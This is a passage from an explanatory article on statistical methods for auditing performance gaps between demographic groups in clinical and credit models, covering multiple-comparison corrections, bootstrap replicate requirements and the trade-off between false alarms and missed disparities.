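Testing all pairs covers the most comparisons, but many pairs consist of two small groups, so their estimated differences have large standard errors and must also meet a stricter cut-off. Sutariya and Petersen warn that with so many tests, an audit is likely to find no significant differences even when some are large enough to matter. They also question whether comparing some pairs, such as women and young women, is meaningful.

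Comparing every group with a single large reference group gives more precise gaps but leaves differences among the other groups untested. Choosing the best-performing group as the reference after seeing the results also brings back the bias of the largest gap. Kanziga and colleagues chose Kenya as the reference for their four-country credit data and described it as the largest national sample, but their data include 8,735 people from Rwanda and 6,068 from Kenya. They say they have not yet tested how the choice of reference country affects the results.

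Comparing each group with everyone else, its complement, avoids having to choose a reference group but can make a gap look smaller. Suppose three groups of equal size have sensitivities of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.60. Each of the last two has a gap of 0.20 from the first group but only 0.10 from its complement, because the complement includes the other group with a sensitivity of 0.60. If the concern is that a score works less well for minorities than for the majority, the majority is the better comparison. The complement suits a broad search in which no group is an obvious reference.

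### Groups found by searching the data

Auditors don't always know in advance which groups to test. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, used an algorithm to find groups of chest X-rays on which a model for detecting an enlarged heart performed unusually. The model's accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the 15 groups the algorithm found, and from 0.80 to 0.94 across 17 groups defined by recorded facts such as sex, race and type of image. Its sensitivity differed significantly between X-rays inside and outside the group for 7 of the 15 discovered groups and 6 of the 17 recorded ones.

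Some of the larger gaps arise because the algorithm uses the model's own predictions to form groups. The group with the lowest accuracy consisted mostly of images the model had classified as positive. Such a group must have a high sensitivity (0.98) and a low specificity (0.02), whoever the patients are. Bissoto and colleagues found that the angle of the image and devices such as pacemakers explained the groups better than demographic attributes did. The results are useful for finding where a model fails, but they are not estimates of demographic gaps.

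Searching through many candidate groups exaggerates gaps, just as picking the largest gap does, so Cherian and Candès suggest searching for groups in one half of the data and testing them on the other, as *FairTree* does. On the first half, the auditor fits a regression tree, which repeatedly splits people by their characteristics to separate high error rates from low ones. Each final branch defines a group. The auditor then tests only those groups on the second half and corrects for the number of groups tested, not the number searched.

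Splitting the data leaves only half of it for testing, so it helps only when the search is wide. Suppose the auditor carries four groups forward to the test. The Bonferroni multiplier for four groups is 2.50, but halving the data makes each standard error 1.41 times as large, so the gap must exceed 3.53 of the full-sample standard errors. Testing every candidate on all the data would require 3.02 for 20 candidates and 3.89 for 500. Splitting has the lower cut-off once there are more than about 120 candidates. Testing on patients who arrive after the search is better still, because the auditor can then search all the existing data.

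Simultaneous bounds are an alternative to splitting, since they stay valid whichever group the auditor picks.

### Percentiles beyond the replicates

A Bonferroni correction puts each limit of a percentile bootstrap interval far out in the tail, so estimating it takes many replicates. In *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data*, Akre-Bhide, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used phone and watch data from 245 people with depression to predict their answers to 15 questions about mood and motivation. They tried five lengths of recording and two sets of inputs, which makes 150 comparisons, and applied a Bonferroni correction to percentile intervals for the AUC. Each limit must then cut off 0.05/300 of the replicates, or one in 6,000, but they drew only 1,000 replicates.

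When there are too few bootstrap replicates for the corrected interval, most software gives no warning and returns limits close to the smallest and largest replicates. The range of 1,000 replicates is a 99.8% interval, but the correction for 150 comparisons requires a 99.97% one. The union bound then only guarantees a family-wise error rate of at most 30%, instead of 5%. If the replicates are roughly normal, the limits will lie about 3.24 standard errors from the centre instead of 3.59, and they will move by about a third of a standard error from one run to the next.

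The number of replicates also limits how small a bootstrap p-value can be. With 1,000 replicates, the minimum is about 0.001, so no comparison could reach the corrected cut-off of 0.0003.

There are four remedies:

- Draw more replicates. At least 20 beyond each limit is a reasonable minimum, which means 16,000 for the hospital's 20 comparisons and 120,000 for 150.
- Use the bootstrap only for the standard error and multiply it by the normal value, 3.02 for 20 comparisons. A thousand replicates are then plenty, but the result relies on the bell curve far into the tails, where it is least trustworthy for small groups.
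- Use a formula. Newcombe's interval works at any level, and Kanziga and colleagues point out that the number of replicates does not limit the p-value from DeLong's method.
- Bootstrap the largest deviation. This needs only the 95th percentile of one list, and 1,000 replicates leave 50 values beyond it.

Cherian and Candès use the second remedy to compute p-values for Benjamini–Hochberg. They estimate each standard error from the median distance between the replicates and the observed gap, which a few extreme replicates cannot distort.

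None of these corrections would fully fix the sensor study's intervals. In each resample, Akre-Bhide and colleagues drew 100 answers from each of the same 50 test participants, so the intervals leave out variation between people. The 150 comparisons also exclude the demographic ones, which compared AUCs by age, sex, ethnicity and two measures of symptoms. Those used a signed-rank test that was presumably run on the replicates and so would have treated them as independent observations.

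### Whether to correct at all

Some researchers reject these corrections. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in 1990 that they discard real findings to guard against an implausible situation, in which chance explains every association in the data. In 1998 Thomas Perneger objected that the meaning of a result should not depend on how many other tests somebody ran.

Perneger's objection is strong if a reader sees all 20 comparisons. It is much weaker if the hospital highlights group B because that gap was the largest, since the other 19 comparisons then influenced what the reader sees. Rothman's premise seems right for audits, because true gaps are rarely exactly zero. But an auditor can still mistakenly claim that a gap exceeds a tolerance, and the chance of at least one such claim grows with the number of groups tested.

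A correction widens the interval around each estimate but leaves the estimate unchanged. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, instead propose a multilevel model, which estimates all the groups together and shrinks their estimates towards one another. This makes extreme gaps smaller, so the model produces fewer false alarms without a separate correction.

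Pooling addresses a weakness of Bonferroni, that significant estimates can overstate the true gap. The hospital's estimated gap would have to exceed 0.242 to be significant among 20 comparisons. If the true gap were 0.15, every significant estimate in the right direction would therefore overstate it by at least 60%. But pooling can hide a group that is unlike the others.

Other auditors make no correction because they regard their work as descriptive. Kanziga and colleagues made no adjustment across four demographic attributes and three types of prediction, and said that they did not treat the results by type of prediction as formal tests. Their main findings hardly need an adjustment. The model's rate of reliance on its opaque component differed by 22 percentage points between Ugandan and Kenyan respondents, which is more than seven standard errors by a rough calculation from the sample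 sizes. For smaller gaps, how a paper describes the results matters more than whether it calls the work descriptive. If it calls some gaps violations, it has drawn conclusions from them, and readers need to know how many comparisons it made.

*The Impact of COVID-19 on Mortality in Italy* reviews the debate over whether to correct for multiple comparisons. Missing a real disparity is also an error, and the paper uses an airport metal detector to show that avoiding false alarms could be the wrong priority in some cases. It finds no consensus, since some statisticians recommend corrections for exploratory work and others only for well-defined hypotheses. *The STROBE guidelines and the Αristotelian mesotes curve*, a 2026 discussion of clinical research, adds that clinicians who see only corrected results may never hear about borderline findings.

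The balance between false alarms and missed disparities depends on how many gaps are real. Suppose five of the hospital's 20 true gaps are 2.8 standard errors and the other 15 are zero. Without a correction, the audit will on average find four of the five and raise 0.75 false alarms. With Bonferroni, it will find about two and raise 0.04, so it will raise 0.7 fewer false alarms but miss two more disparities. If only one gap is real, it will raise 0.9 fewer false alarms and miss 0.4 more disparities.

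A correction can do further harm if readers take a large p-value as evidence that there is no gap. In *Multimodal Remote Digital Phenotyping for Detecting and Tracking Early Parkinsonian Change*, Adnan, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) tested a video-based model that identifies carriers of a gene linked to Parkinson's disease. The model misclassified 3 of 21 samples from people aged 20 to 39 (14.3%) and 2 of 80 from people aged 60 to 79 (2.5%). After correction for the false discovery rate, the p-value was 0.26 for age and 1.00 for race, with only 20 samples from non-White participants.

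Adnan and colleagues reported no significant bias and took this as a sign that demographic differences were not driving the model's results, though they advised caution because the groups were small. The correction did not change this finding, since the counts imply an uncorrected p-value for age of about 0.09. But Newcombe's interval for the gap between the youngest and oldest groups runs from 0.01 to 0.32 without a correction, and the error rate for non-White participants could be from 1% to 24%, uncertainty that a p-value of 1.00 does not show.

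An audit can serve both aims by separating them, as Tang and colleagues do when they distinguish screening for possible violations from certifying violations. For screening, the auditor reports every comparison with its ordinary 95% interval and states how many there were. Before claiming publicly that a score fails a particular group, the auditor uses the corrected interval or tests that group again on new patients. If the hospital's true gap is 0.175, a new study with 300 cases from group A would need about 70 from group B to have an 80% chance of confirming the gap as its single planned comparison. If the study repeated all 20 comparisons with a Bonferroni correction, it would need about 155 cases from group B for the same chance.
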